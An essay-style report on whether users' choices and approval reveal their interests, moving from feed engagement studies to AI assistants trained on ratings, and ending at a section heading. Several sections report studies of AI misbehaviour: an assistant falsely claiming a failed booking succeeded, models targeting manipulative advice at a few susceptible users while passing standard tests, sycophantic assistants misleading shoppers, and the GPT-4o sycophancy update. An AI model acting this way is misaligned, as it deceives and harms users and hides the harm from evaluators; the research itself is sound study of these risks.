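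Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, use a bowl of potato chips to show why people's choices may not reveal what is good for them. A guest at a party eats nearly all the chips before noticing. The host could conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, and that might be right. But the guest may be hoping that somebody will move the bowl out of reach, in which case refilling it makes things worse. Refilling a bowl of salad would probably have been fine, so the host needs to know something about the food as well as how fast it disappears.

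### A pleasure today that costs more tomorrow

One explanation for the empty bowl is present bias, the tendency to give extra weight to whatever happens now. Economists often describe it with the beta-delta model, which David Laibson made popular in the 1990s. It gives the value that a person places today on a run of good and bad days:

$$U_t = u_t + \beta\left(\delta u_{t+1} + \delta^2 u_{t+2} + \dots\right)$$

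Each *u* measures how good or bad one day is. The number δ discounts each further day by the same proportion, which is ordinary impatience. The number β applies once to everything after today. If β is 1, there is no present bias, and a plan that looks right on Monday still looks right on Friday unless something has changed.

Suppose that watching videos until two in the morning is worth 10 to Ruth tonight, the tiredness tomorrow is worth −15, β is 0.6 and δ is 1. Tonight she values the plan at 10 − 0.6 × 15 = 1, so she stays up. If she had considered it yesterday, both the fun and the tiredness would have been in the future, so she would have valued it at 0.6 × (10 − 15) = −3 and rejected it. Her choice changes only because the fun now counts in full while the tiredness is still discounted.

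A learning system whose log contains only Ruth's choice tonight, and not the plan she made yesterday, will offer her more videos. Economists who use the model usually side with yesterday's plan. They set β to 1 when they judge how well off she is, which makes the late night a net loss of 5. They reason that β applies to whichever day happens to be today, so it reflects how close the pleasure is, not how good it is. This is plausible for late nights, but plans can be wrong too. For example, someone might resolve every week to skip dessert, eat it anyway, and be glad she did.

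For a pleasure worth 10, Ruth's plan and her choice conflict only if tomorrow's harm is between 10 and about 16.7 (10 divided by 0.6). Outside that range she would decide the same way on either day, accepting the pleasure if the harm is smaller and refusing it if the harm is larger. Most choices may well fall outside the range. But inside it, the record of her choices always errs towards indulging, so collecting more of it doesn't make the errors cancel out.

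### Two selves and one session

Kleinberg and his colleagues model what happens when a platform learns from such a record. They assume that the platform wants only to make its users happy, so any harm in the model comes from misreading them. Each user has two selves. The impulsive one reacts to the item on the screen and, if it appeals, moves straight on to the next. The reflective one decides what to do only when the impulsive one isn't interested, but it also decides whether to open the app. The researchers treat the reflective self's preferences as the person's real ones.

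Three quantities describe the content. Its value, *v*, is what an item is worth on average to the reflective self while she is still interested. After each item she stays interested with probability *q*. The chance that an item hooks the impulsive self is *p*, which the researchers call moreishness. Every item also takes time that she could have spent on something else, worth *W*. A session therefore has a stretch she wanted, followed by a stretch in which she is done but can't yet tear herself away. On average, the benefit *S* and the number of items *T* are

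$$S = \frac{v - W}{1 - q} - \frac{pW}{1 - p}, \qquad T = \frac{1}{1 - q} + \frac{p}{1 - p}$$

as long as *S* isn't negative. If it would be, she stays away. The table uses invented values (*v* = 3, *W* = 1, *q* = 0.5) and changes only the moreishness.

| Moreishness (*p*) | Items per session | Benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 0 |
| Above 0.8 | 0 (she quits) | 0 |

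As a platform makes its content harder to stop consuming, a user's sessions grow from two items to six, but she benefits less with each change. Her use peaks exactly where her benefit reaches zero, and if the platform goes any further, she deletes the app. A company that took her long sessions as a sign of happiness would not expect her to leave.

Long sessions aren't always a bad sign. If moreishness stays at zero and *q* rises to 0.8, she also sees five items on average, but the benefit is 10 instead of 1. The platform can't tell these two sessions apart by their length. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that use is a good guide when no content is very moreish and all of it has about the same value. They also show that use can be misleading even without impulse, as when a long series of instructional videos keeps someone watching although one short video would have answered her question.

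The model probably overstates the user's foresight. It assumes that her reflective self correctly forecasts what a visit will be worth, so on average she never loses by going. Someone who underestimates the pull could keep returning even though each visit leaves her worse off.

### What people do when they can set a limit

*Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) reports an experiment that measured how much of their own app use real people would rule out in advance. In 2020, about 2,000 American adults installed an app that recorded their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. The researchers let a randomly chosen group set daily limits for each app, which took effect the next day and in most cases couldn't be lifted on the spot. Nobody paid them to use the limits, but 78 per cent set limits that constrained their use and kept them into the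 final weeks. The group's use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16 per cent, over twelve weeks. On average, participants would give up $4.20 to keep the feature for three weeks.

The beta-delta model predicts this willingness to pay. If Ruth knew yesterday that she would give in tonight, she would have paid up to 3 units to have the videos locked. Setting a limit is also a choice, so the experiment shows a conflict between two revealed preferences.

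A separate, randomly chosen group earned $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use over three weeks. They cut it by 56 minutes a day, and in the three weeks after the payments stopped they still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the others, which suggests that using less now makes it easier to use less later. Allcott and colleagues combined this habit effect with the results for limits in a model, and attributed 31 per cent of use, or 48 minutes a day, to self-control problems. The figure depends on assumptions about demand and habits. The participants had also volunteered for the study, and the researchers guided them through setting limits during the surveys, which they think made the limits more effective.

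Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) look back on the experiment in *Digital addiction* and stress how much people differ. Self-control problems added less than 10 minutes of phone use a day for 22 per cent of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13 per cent. About 42 per cent did not want to change how long they spent on their phones. A system that assumed everyone overused their phone would misjudge many of them as badly as one that assumed nobody did.

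Cutting back raised the paid group's overall wellbeing score by only 0.09 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely people's scores ordinarily spread). Better concentration accounted for much of this, and happiness, anxiety and depression didn't change significantly. The smaller gain from limits could have been due to chance. Apps that people overuse can also still do more good than harm. The researchers value the loss from self-control problems at about $20 billion a year across the United States, and cite estimates that a single platform gives its users benefits of $50 billion to over $300 billion. What people plan for themselves is better evidence of what is good for them than what they do in the moment, but it isn't conclusive, and the wellbeing surveys covered at most six weeks of reduced use.

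### What Twitter showed people and what they wanted to see

A time limit shows that someone wants less of an app, but not which parts of it she wants less of. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) asked 806 Twitter users about individual tweets in February 2023. For each person, they collected the ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown first and the ten latest tweets from accounts the person followed. The ranking selected tweets by predicting what the person would reply to, repost or linger over. Participants saw the two sets shuffled together and said whether they wanted to see more tweets like each one.

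Users rated the ranked tweets 0.06 standard deviations higher overall than those in the plain list, a very small difference. They rated the ranked political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower than those in the plain list. The ranking also selected more angry tweets and more tweets hostile to the other political side. Yet it clearly raised use. In a long-running experiment, Twitter kept some users on a mostly chronological feed, and they saw about 38 per cent fewer tweets a day.

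People's considered answers about what they want from a feed evidently have biases of their own. Milli and colleagues simulated a feed based on such answers by keeping the ten tweets each person had rated highest. It was less angry and less partisan, but mainly because it dropped tweets from the other political side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common. The pool held only about twenty tweets per person, so a real platform might do better. The sample was also younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users as a whole.

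### Why coming back is also weak evidence

The companies knew that clicks were a poor guide and tried to find better ones. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports on a workshop with staff from seven large platforms. YouTube, which had relied on clicks alone, added watch time in 2012. Five of the seven platforms asked users about individual items, such as whether a post was worth their time, and trained models to predict how other users would answer. One platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and real answers, which is weak. Most platforms also factored quality scores into their rankings.

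Retention, or whether people keep coming back, ranked above all these measures. The number of active users is the only non-financial figure that most listed platforms report with their quarterly results, according to *Ranking by engagement* (2023). Retention has an advantage over clicks because it gives people time to get fed up. Facebook once removed some of its quality filters, mainly those against clickbait, for a random group of users. They were more active than everyone else after a month but less active after two years. Jonathan Stray, who co-wrote the workshop paper, argues in Tech Policy Press' *Ranking content on signals other than user engagement* that someone who returns to a product for months or years is probably getting something out of it.

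An assistant can probably learn what is good for people from what they choose, but *Hesitation and Tolerance in Recommender Systems* (2024) notes, citing earlier research, that people also return to a service out of habit or compulsion, or because they have nowhere else to go. Some even return to things they wish didn't exist. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2025), Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues ran experiments on TikTok and Instagram with college students, using real incentives. The students benefited from the apps by the usual measure, but the result turned negative once the researchers counted the harm to people who stay off the apps while everyone else is on them. A user can therefore sensibly keep her account and still prefer a world without the platform.

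Retention is ambiguous in the same way as session length. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (July 2026) reports that people came back about 2.7 hours sooner after sessions of more than 20 minutes than after shorter ones. The paper treats this as a step towards retention, though it says the link may not be causal. The pattern would appear whether the longer sessions were good for people or just left them wanting more.

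Wellbeing has proved hard to change, or at least hard to measure. In 2018 Facebook changed its ranking to favour what it called meaningful social interaction, then surveyed 100,000 people and compared them with a group that had gone six months without the change. It found no difference in general wellbeing. Cunningham and colleagues warn that such results don't prove ranking has no effect, because these experiments miss small effects and effects that spread from one person to another. Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Long Term User Value* (2025) recommends asking narrower questions, about whether people regret their time on a platform or feel they have lost control of it.

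### Wanting without liking

The assumption that Ruth's late night is worth 10 to her while it lasts may also be wrong. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge and his colleagues found that the brain processes that make an animal pursue something are partly separate from those that make it enjoy it. In a 1989 experiment, they destroyed almost all the dopamine in part of rats' brains. The rats would no longer eat and had to be fed by tube, but they still licked their lips when sugar water touched their tongues, as other rats do at a pleasant taste. In later work, electrical stimulation could make rats eat more without any sign that they enjoyed it more. Berridge and Terry Robinson used the distinction to explain addicts who crave a drug more and more while enjoying it no more than before, or less.

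Present bias makes Ruth give too much weight to a real pleasure. When wanting and liking diverge, she may get hardly any pleasure from what she wants, and the 10 in the example might really be a 2. Her choice would then be a bad one even if only tonight mattered. Clicks and return visits record wanting. A thumbs-up is closer to liking, but she can like an answer that does her no good. It is uncertain how far findings about rats and drugs apply to someone reaching for a phone.

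Some engineers have built a similar split into recommender systems. *Recommendation and Temptation* (2024) models a user whose choices depend on both an item's temptation, which is its immediate appeal, and its enrichment. It defines enrichment as whatever users genuinely wish to optimise, which assumes that such a thing exists.

### Is there a true preference underneath?

The economist Robert Sugden doubts that we can learn what is good for people from what they choose. In *Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent* (2016), Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Sugden criticise economists who try to "purify" people's preferences by removing the effects of bias and respecting what is left. This approach treats each person as a perfectly rational agent inside an error-prone shell that distorts the agent's wishes. They argue that psychology gives no reason to believe such an agent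 exists.

A cafeteria customer may pick cake when the cake is at the front of the counter and fruit when the fruit is. Even if he reasoned perfectly and knew everything relevant, including how the display affects him, he might still feel like cake on one day and fruit on the other, without making a mistake on either. In that case, correcting his errors would not reveal a single preference. Cunningham and colleagues cite a similar case from Meta. When users had to opt in to hiding the number of likes on posts, 0.72 per cent did so, but when hiding was the default, 35 per cent left the numbers hidden. Some of the difference is surely due to inertia, but it is hard to say which figure is closer to what users truly want, or whether most of them want anything in particular.

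Sugden would judge an arrangement by the opportunities it gives people to get whatever they turn out to want, even if their wants are inconsistent. His objection counts against setting β to 1 and calling the result Ruth's real preference, and against Kleinberg and colleagues' decision to side with the reflective self. It is weaker against limits that people set on their own phones, because they asked for the restriction and nobody had to uncover their true selves. Sugden can answer that the wish to lift the limit at midnight is just as much theirs. But an assistant can hold Ruth to an earlier instruction, and let her withdraw it after a short wait, without deciding which Ruth is the real one. In the beta-delta model, even a short wait can turn a choice about now into a choice about later. Allcott and colleagues' experiment included limits that people could extend only after a delay of 2,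 5 or 20 minutes.

### From feeds to assistants

Much of this carries over to assistants. The ratings that companies train them on (the subject of the next section) are also given at the moment of use, and Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that retention targets push assistants in the same direction as feeds. An assistant may even have more room to err than a feed, because it writes each reply for one reader. Kleinberg and colleagues compare a platform to a host who can engineer chips with great precision, but a feed mostly has to choose among posts that other people have made.

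Other parts of the precedent fit assistants badly. Many tasks people bring to an assistant have a clear end, so a short session may mean that the formula worked or that the user gave up. The trap that Bursztyn and colleagues describe should also be weaker, because Ruth's friends won't leave her out if she stops consulting an assistant. The 31 per cent figure is about social media and browsers, so it can't be assumed to apply to conversations about Paul.

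The biggest difference between an assistant and a feed is that an assistant can ask people what they want. A feed has to infer from Ruth's scrolling whether she wants to be soothed or to find out where she stands. An assistant could ask her on a calm Sunday what she would like it to do the next time she pastes in Paul's messages late at night. It would then have her earlier plan, in her own words, as well as her choice that night. Anderson and colleagues suggest letting users choose a role for the assistant, such as a coach who challenges them. Such tools may reach few people unless the assistant brings them up, since on most platforms at most a few per cent of users use the controls over their feeds.

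But asking can also influence the answer. Ruth would probably say yes to both "Would you like help feeling calmer about Paul?" and "Would you like to find out where you stand with him?", but the two questions lead to different conversations. By September, her answer would also reflect months of the assistant's replies. Platforms have found that small changes in wording change how people answer surveys. According to Cunningham and colleagues, a company can try different wordings until it finds an innocuous question whose answers justify a more controversial change. A provider could do the same with the questions its assistant asks, and Ruth would see only the version it chose.

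## How can training on users' approval work against their later interests?

Ruth can tell at once whether an answer about Paul is clear and kind, but whether it is good advice depends on what happens after she acts on it. She rates it before then, so her rating depends partly on how she expects things to turn out, and the answer itself may shape much of that expectation. If the assistant tells her that Paul clearly still cares, she becomes more hopeful about the next few months and finds the answer more helpful. The company then adjusts the assistant towards answers that earn high ratings, and so towards answers that make people more hopeful.

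Training on users' approval can work against their later interests even if no one lies or rates carelessly. This only requires that people rate an answer before they see its consequences, and that the answer affects what they expect those consequences to be. Both are true of a lot of advice, since people tend to ask about things they can't yet judge for themselves.

A company could wait and ask Ruth in November, but Anderson and colleagues point out that such late feedback is sparse and noisy, and that training drifts towards whatever signal is plentiful. A thumbs-up arrives within seconds and applies to one answer. By November, Ruth has had dozens of conversations with the assistant and much else has happened to her, so it is hard to tell which answer is to blame.

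### Foresight and hindsight

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, put the problem into mathematics by comparing two ways to value a conversation. Slightly simplified, they are

$$V_{\text{foresight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b(z)}\left[U(s, z)\right], \qquad V_{\text{hindsight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim w}\left[U(s, z)\right]$$

Here *z* is the user's state of mind when the conversation ends, and *s* is the true state of the world, such as what Paul feels. *U* is how well things will go for her if the world is in state *s* and she acts as someone in state of mind *z* would. The two formulas differ only in where *s* comes from. Foresight value takes it from *b*(*z*), her beliefs after the conversation, while hindsight value takes it from *w*, the predictions of a separate model that wasn't given the assistant's answer.

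An answer can therefore raise the foresight value either by leading her to a better decision or by making her believe the world is more favorable than it is. Only a better decision raises the hindsight value, because nothing the assistant tells her affects *w*. The separate model may well be wrong about the world, but the assistant can't raise its score by making that model less accurate.

The difference is easy to measure in shopping. Suppose Ruth needs a television with a very sharp 8K picture. Liang and colleagues give her 0 if she buys nothing and −1 if she buys one that doesn't meet her requirement. If she buys a suitable one, her score is the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price she paid. If the two suitable televisions cost £800 and £1,000, she scores 1 for the cheaper one and 800/1,000 = 0.8 for the other.

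Now suppose none of the televisions in the shop has 8K. An honest assistant tells her so, and she leaves with nothing and scores 0. A dishonest one tells her the cheapest has it, so she buys it, expecting a score of 1, but gets −1. The false answer is rated one point higher than the honest one if she rates the conversation as she leaves the shop, but one point lower if she rates it after unpacking the television.

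Liang and colleagues trained an assistant on immediate ratings, and it told a customer who required 8K that two televisions had it, when neither did. The version trained with hindsight told the customer that none of the televisions had it.

### An experiment with shops, restaurants and courses

The researchers built three settings in which an assistant advises a customer choosing a product, a restaurant or an online course. The customer always has three options, and only the assistant can see the full table of their features. The assistants were two small open models from Meta, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. A larger one, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer. It talked to the assistants of two rival shops, decided what to buy, and said which shop had served it better. The team collected 11,000 such comparisons for each setting.

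In one version, the simulated customer compared the shops right after the conversations. In the other, it first learned whether its purchase met the requirement. The researchers call this partial hindsight, because the customer learns nothing about the options it didn't buy. This second version gives the method its name, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation.

With immediate ratings, satisfaction rose throughout training while the customers' real results got worse. By the end, Llama-2-7B had an average rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but its customers' average score was −0.71, worse than if they had bought nothing. With partial hindsight, the average rating was 0.41 and the customers' score was 0.18. The gap was smaller with a training method that learns from a fixed set of comparisons instead of repeatedly generating new answers to be scored, but customers still averaged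 −0.51. The restaurant and course settings showed the same pattern.

A simulated customer might be more gullible than a real one. To check, the team gave people ten of the scenarios, with 30 people for each, and in every scenario the majority preferred the same shop as the simulated customer. In the main human study, 200 people shopped with one of two versions of Llama-3-8B and rated it twice, before and after they learned whether their purchase was suitable.

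| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with partial hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average score for the purchase | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate (buyers could return the item) | 64% | 23% |

The top row is the most worrying for a provider because people liked the two assistants about equally when they left the shop. A company that tested both on its users' immediate approval would have had no reason to prefer the honest one.

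The experiment shows that the mechanism works, but not how strong it is in commercial assistants. The models were small, the researchers trained them only on ratings, and the assistant always knew facts that the customer couldn't look up. The researchers also gave the participants their requirement, and the participants learned the outcome within minutes. Outside the shop, the damage was slight. On a general test of sycophancy (lower is better), Llama-3-8B scored 0.685 before the training, 0.700 after training on immediate ratings and 0.667 after training with hindsight.

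### What a simulated outcome leaves out

Feedback given in hindsight can correct only the problems that users have discovered by then. Liang and colleagues report a case in which a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two dishwashers had them, one at $950 and the other at $770. The assistant trained with partial hindsight recommended the $950 one as the only suitable choice. The customer bought it, and it did have adjustable racks, so nothing in the feedback counted against the assistant. By the researchers' measure, the purchase was worth only 770/950, or about 0.81. They also tried full hindsight, in which the customer learns about every option, but real customers rarely do.

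The simulation also has to extend far enough into the future. Liang and colleagues prove that each further step shrinks the possible error from stopping early by the same proportion, so a long enough simulation can get as close as needed to the full outcome. The length required depends on how much weight later days get. If each day counts for 1 per cent less than the day before, a simulation that stops after a month could still miss up to 73 per cent of the largest possible difference between two answers. One that stops after seven months, which is how long Ruth waited, could miss up to 12 per cent.

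Ruth's problem is also harder because no table lists Paul's feelings the way one lists the features of every television. A model could simulate what happens if she speaks to him, and its prediction wouldn't depend on what the assistant had told her, so training wouldn't reward the assistant for flattering her. But if the model wrongly predicted that frank conversations always go well, training would teach the assistant to push everyone into them. The researchers acknowledge that complex situations with many stages will need simulations that adapt to the person and the context.

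### When the answer changes what people want

Liang and colleagues assume that the customer still wants 8K when the television arrives. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption. In its model, the person's reward function (a rule that gives each outcome a score) can change, including as a result of the assistant's actions.

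In one example, Alice asks her assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any later request for fast food. An assistant trained to maximise her future satisfaction might soothe her worries about her health instead of encouraging her to eat well, because that satisfies her more. Alice ends up eating badly, but she feels no guilt and is truly satisfied. She would have been horrified by this outcome when she made the request, but asking her in hindsight wouldn't reveal the problem because by then she approves.

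In another example, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, but seeing one makes him want to see more. He rates the first exposure −100 and each later one 100. If a system adds up his ratings as he gives them, the total is 0 after two exposures and 100 after three, so the longer its expected interaction with Bob, the stronger its incentive to change what he wants.

Judging everything by what Bob wanted at the start can also work against him. If he already believed in conspiracies when the system learned what he wanted, it would keep pulling him back to them, even after he had begun to doubt them. Carroll and colleagues call this lock-in. They compare eight standards a designer might choose and find a fault in each.

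| Whose judgement counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| The person at each moment | Pays the system to make the person easier to please |
| The person at the end | Ignores everything the person objected to on the way |
| The person at the start | Can lock the person into old wants |
| The person as they would have become without the system | Gives up on helping them become any wiser than that |
| The person at each moment, if the system leaves their development unchanged | May leave the system nothing useful to do |
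| The person at the next step only | Misses later costs, and can still reward influence |
| One version of the person that the designer considers correct | Someone has to choose that version |
| Every version of the person, each of which must be at least as well off as with no system | Often only doing nothing qualifies |

They think ordinary RLHF is closest to the second row, since raters judge an answer after reading it, when it has already affected them.

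Looking further ahead is only a partial solution. It helps with clickbait because it takes into account the trust users later lose. In Bob's case, however, looking further ahead makes the manipulation rewarding. Carroll and colleagues conclude that no choice of time span removes every incentive to influence people. They remain cautiously optimistic because people help friends whose wants change, even without a theory of how to do it.

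This argument is about what a perfect optimiser would do, and real training is much cruder. Experiments are needed to find out whether training on approval leads models to influence people in practice.

### Feedback from the users themselves

In most preference-based training, the raters are paid strangers, and the assistant has no information about them. It can learn what pleases people in general but can't tailor its answers to one rater's weaknesses. It can do this when the raters are its users, because their messages reveal a great deal about them. The provider also doesn't have to pay users for their ratings.

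*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens when a model is trained on users' thumbs-ups and thumbs-downs. Other models played the users, and some of these simulated users approved of answers that were bad for them. The assistant behaved well at first but learned to give such answers within a few rounds of training. In a booking task where the booking tool failed and the user couldn't see the error, it learned to claim that the booking had gone through.

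The team then made only 2 per cent of the simulated users susceptible. The assistant learned to recognise these users from what it knew about them and gave harmful encouragement only to them, while still giving everyone else sensible advice. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language showed no difference from the original model. An average over all users hides this harm. It would also hide the harm from an assistant that was candid with nearly everyone and soothing only with people as anxious as Ruth.

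The team's remedies worked only partly. Adding conventional safety examples improved the model's test scores but did little to stop the behaviour, even when they made up three quarters of the training data. Using another model to filter out bad conversations often helped, but in the booking task the assistant stopped lying about the booking and began talking users out of the trip. When the researchers had a trained model write out its reasoning before answering, it nearly always justified the harmful advice as being for the user's own good. An assistant's stated concern for someone's wellbeing is therefore weak evidence that it serves that person.

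These were simulations with models that are now old, and the researchers admit that some of the feedback was unrealistic. Training over longer conversations was also too unstable to make the behaviour noticeably worse, so the experiment provides little evidence about slow influence over months. Liang and colleagues have since shown that real people also give good ratings to assistants that mislead them. Five months after Williams and colleagues published their results, a much larger case occurred with a commercial assistant.

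### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. OpenAI said the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company changed the model's standing instructions on the night of 27 April to limit this behaviour and began restoring the old version the next day.

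OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed the model's sycophancy on too much attention to short-term feedback and too little to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. A few days later, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explained that the update had combined several changes, including better use of feedback, memory and recent data, and that each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. One change added users' thumbs-ups and thumbs-downs as a further reward signal. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company also thought memory sometimes made the problem worse, though it had no evidence of a general effect.

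OpenAI's automated evaluations of the update generally looked good before its release, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide whether to release a model measured sycophancy. OpenAI gave the users' approval more weight than the testers' concerns and released the update, and later called this the wrong decision.

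The user trial could hardly have caught the problem, because it measured thumbs-ups, which of two answers people preferred, and how much they used the product. A model that has learned to win approval will look like an improvement on a test of approval. The testers' assessment was more accurate because they were judging the model's behaviour rather than whether they had enjoyed it.

OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when its metrics are good. It also said it would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That would be an improvement, but Alice's case shows that users can stay satisfied in the long term with an assistant that works against their interests.

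The episode is good evidence that training on users' approval can make a real product worse, but it can't show how much of the change came from the thumbs-up ratings. Several things changed at once, and the only account of the causes comes from the company itself.

### Does approval cause sycophancy?

Researchers suspected well before 2025 that training on people's preferences was linked to sycophancy. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues found that sycophancy was widespread in AI assistants at the time, and that both people and the reward models trained on their choices often preferred a well-written sycophantic answer. Many later papers have treated preference-based training as the cause.

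Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this should happen. Training of this kind makes every answer more or less likely according to its reward. In the simplest case, all the answers that agree with a user's false belief earn one reward and all the answers that correct it earn another. If *g* is the first reward minus the second, and *k* measures how hard the company optimises, then

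$$\text{odds of agreeing after training} = \text{odds before} \times e^{kg}$$

Suppose that a model agrees with a false belief 30 per cent of the time and that agreeing earns a reward 1 point higher than correcting the belief. After training, it will agree 54 per cent of the time if *k* is 1 and 76 per cent if *k* is 2. If correcting earns 1 point more instead, training with *k* at 1 reduces agreement to 14 per cent. Training can therefore raise or lower agreement, depending on which answers the raters favour. When rewards vary among the agreeing answers and among the correcting ones, a few agreeing answers with extremely high scores can also increase agreement, even if correcting scores better on average. In experiments, Shapira and colleagues found that gaps in reward were common and shifted the models' behaviour in every set-up they tried.

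The formula also implies that training on approval can only amplify a tendency the model already has. It could not make a model that never agrees with false beliefs start doing so, and it could make one that nearly always agrees only slightly worse. This helps explain the most important evidence against the usual account. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy at each stage of training in three small models whose developers publish every stage. Instruction tuning, in which a model learns to imitate examples of good answers, comes between training on general text and training on preferences.

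Yang and colleagues tested three models on how often they abandon a correct answer when the user objects, how often they share the user's stated opinions, and how much they flatter or unduly validate the user in personal advice. The preference stage raised sycophancy in four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. Most of the sycophancy was present before that stage. On the personal advice test, the models scored between 41 and 53 per cent before instruction tuning and between about 75 and 84 per cent after it.

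This weakens the claim that approval is the main source of sycophancy, at least in models of this size trained on these data, but it doesn't rule out approval as a cause. OpenAI says that people or existing models write its instruction-tuning examples, and an existing model may have learned sycophancy from earlier ratings. The open models also weren't trained on feedback from their own users, which OpenAI had added in April 2025. If preference training leaves most of the sycophancy in place, one reason may be that the raters don't mind it.

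Developers' choices about what to reward can make a model more or less sycophantic. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) reports 40 training runs that each emphasised or suppressed a particular value, such as mentorship. Of the 20 runs that emphasised a value, 19 produced a model more sycophantic than a neutral baseline, and all 20 runs that suppressed one produced a less sycophantic model. Most of the differences were too small for a single run to prove much, but the overall pattern is hard to attribute to chance.

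*Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) tests eleven current commercial models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra. It pairs each test with a control that differs only in the user's line, which helps distinguish giving in to the user from changing an answer for another reason. But every test is a single request with no memory of earlier ones, unlike Ruth's conversations since April.

### Where approval is a fair guide

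The case against training on approval is weak for requests like the spreadsheet formula, where people can check the result within minutes. Even Anderson and colleagues, who want assistants to aim at long-term wellbeing, say that training on ratings has made assistants fluent and easy to use. After its bad experience with thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, OpenAI still said they were often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

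Approval is also only one of several signals used in training. OpenAI's list includes whether answers are correct, safe and consistent with the company's written principles, as well as whether users like them. For mathematics and code, a company can replace the rater with a proof checker or automatic tests, whose results don't depend on how pleasing an answer is. Shapira and colleagues note that if a reward of this kind still favours agreement, it was specified wrongly and can be fixed.

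Rewarding a model for correct proofs doesn't teach it to give candid personal advice. Two of Yang and colleagues' models had a further stage of training with checkable rewards after the preference stage. In one of them, agreement with users' opinions rose from 82 to 94 per cent during that stage, a bigger increase than the preference stage caused in any of the nine comparisons. Written principles can cover personal advice, but a person or model still has to judge whether an answer follows them, usually without knowing how things turned out.

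Users can misjudge even technical work. Williams and colleagues cite a study by Wen and others (2024) in which training on human ratings led models to mislead their raters about factual and coding questions. A program can also work when the user first runs it and fail six months later. Some personal help, though, is easy to judge right away. If Ruth asks for a gentler way to open the conversation with Paul, she can read the new sentence aloud and hear whether it sounds like her.

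## What happens to people who bring personal matters to an assistant?

Shopping experiments are easier to score than personal conversations because researchers can check facts, such as whether a television has an 8K picture. Personal conversations have no list of right answers, so researchers have to ask people how they are or read people's messages. Both methods miss a good deal.

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, surveyed 2,028 British adults chosen to match the census. A third had used AI for company, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, and 4 per cent did so daily. Most of these people used general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT rather than companion apps.

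### Measuring whether someone is better off

Kirk and her colleagues used four short questionnaires, and other researchers in this field use many of the same questions.

| Questionnaire | What it asks | Score |
|---|---|---|
| WHO-5 (wellbeing) | How often in the past two weeks the person felt cheerful, calm, active, rested and interested in daily life | 0 to 100, higher is better |
| UCLA-8 (loneliness) | How often the person lacks company or feels left out | 8 to 32, higher is lonelier |
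| PHQ-GAD-4 (depression and anxiety) | Two questions about low mood and two about worry | 0 to 6 for each pair, with 3 or more suggesting a possible disorder |
| Lubben-6 (social ties) | How many relatives and friends the person sees, can confide in and can call on for help | 0 to 30, higher is better connected |

These questions are mostly about how people feel, and none covers whether Ruth got what she wanted, so they suit a hedonist better than a desire theorist.

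Regret gets closer to what she wanted, but this research has no standard questionnaire for it. Liang and colleagues asked their shoppers whether they wanted to return the item. Researchers who read chat logs look for remarks such as "I should have listened to my own intuition". Both methods miss problems people haven't discovered yet, as does any rating given in hindsight.

Researchers usually report differences between groups in standard deviations. A difference of 0.2, conventionally considered small, means that a random person from the group that did better would score higher than a random person from the other group about 56 times in 100, compared with 50 if the groups did not differ.

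Surveys can show that people who confide in chatbots are more anxious, but not why. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) cites recent surveys that link frequent personal conversations with AI to anxiety and depression, and says it is unclear which leads to which. Ruth might feel anxious because she keeps asking about Paul, or keep asking because she feels anxious. A randomised trial can separate these explanations, because chance decides who gets which assistant. But trials last only weeks, and the researchers choose when people talk and often what they talk about. Chat logs record what people do of their own accord, but not what happens after the conversation ends.

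### Most people say they follow the advice

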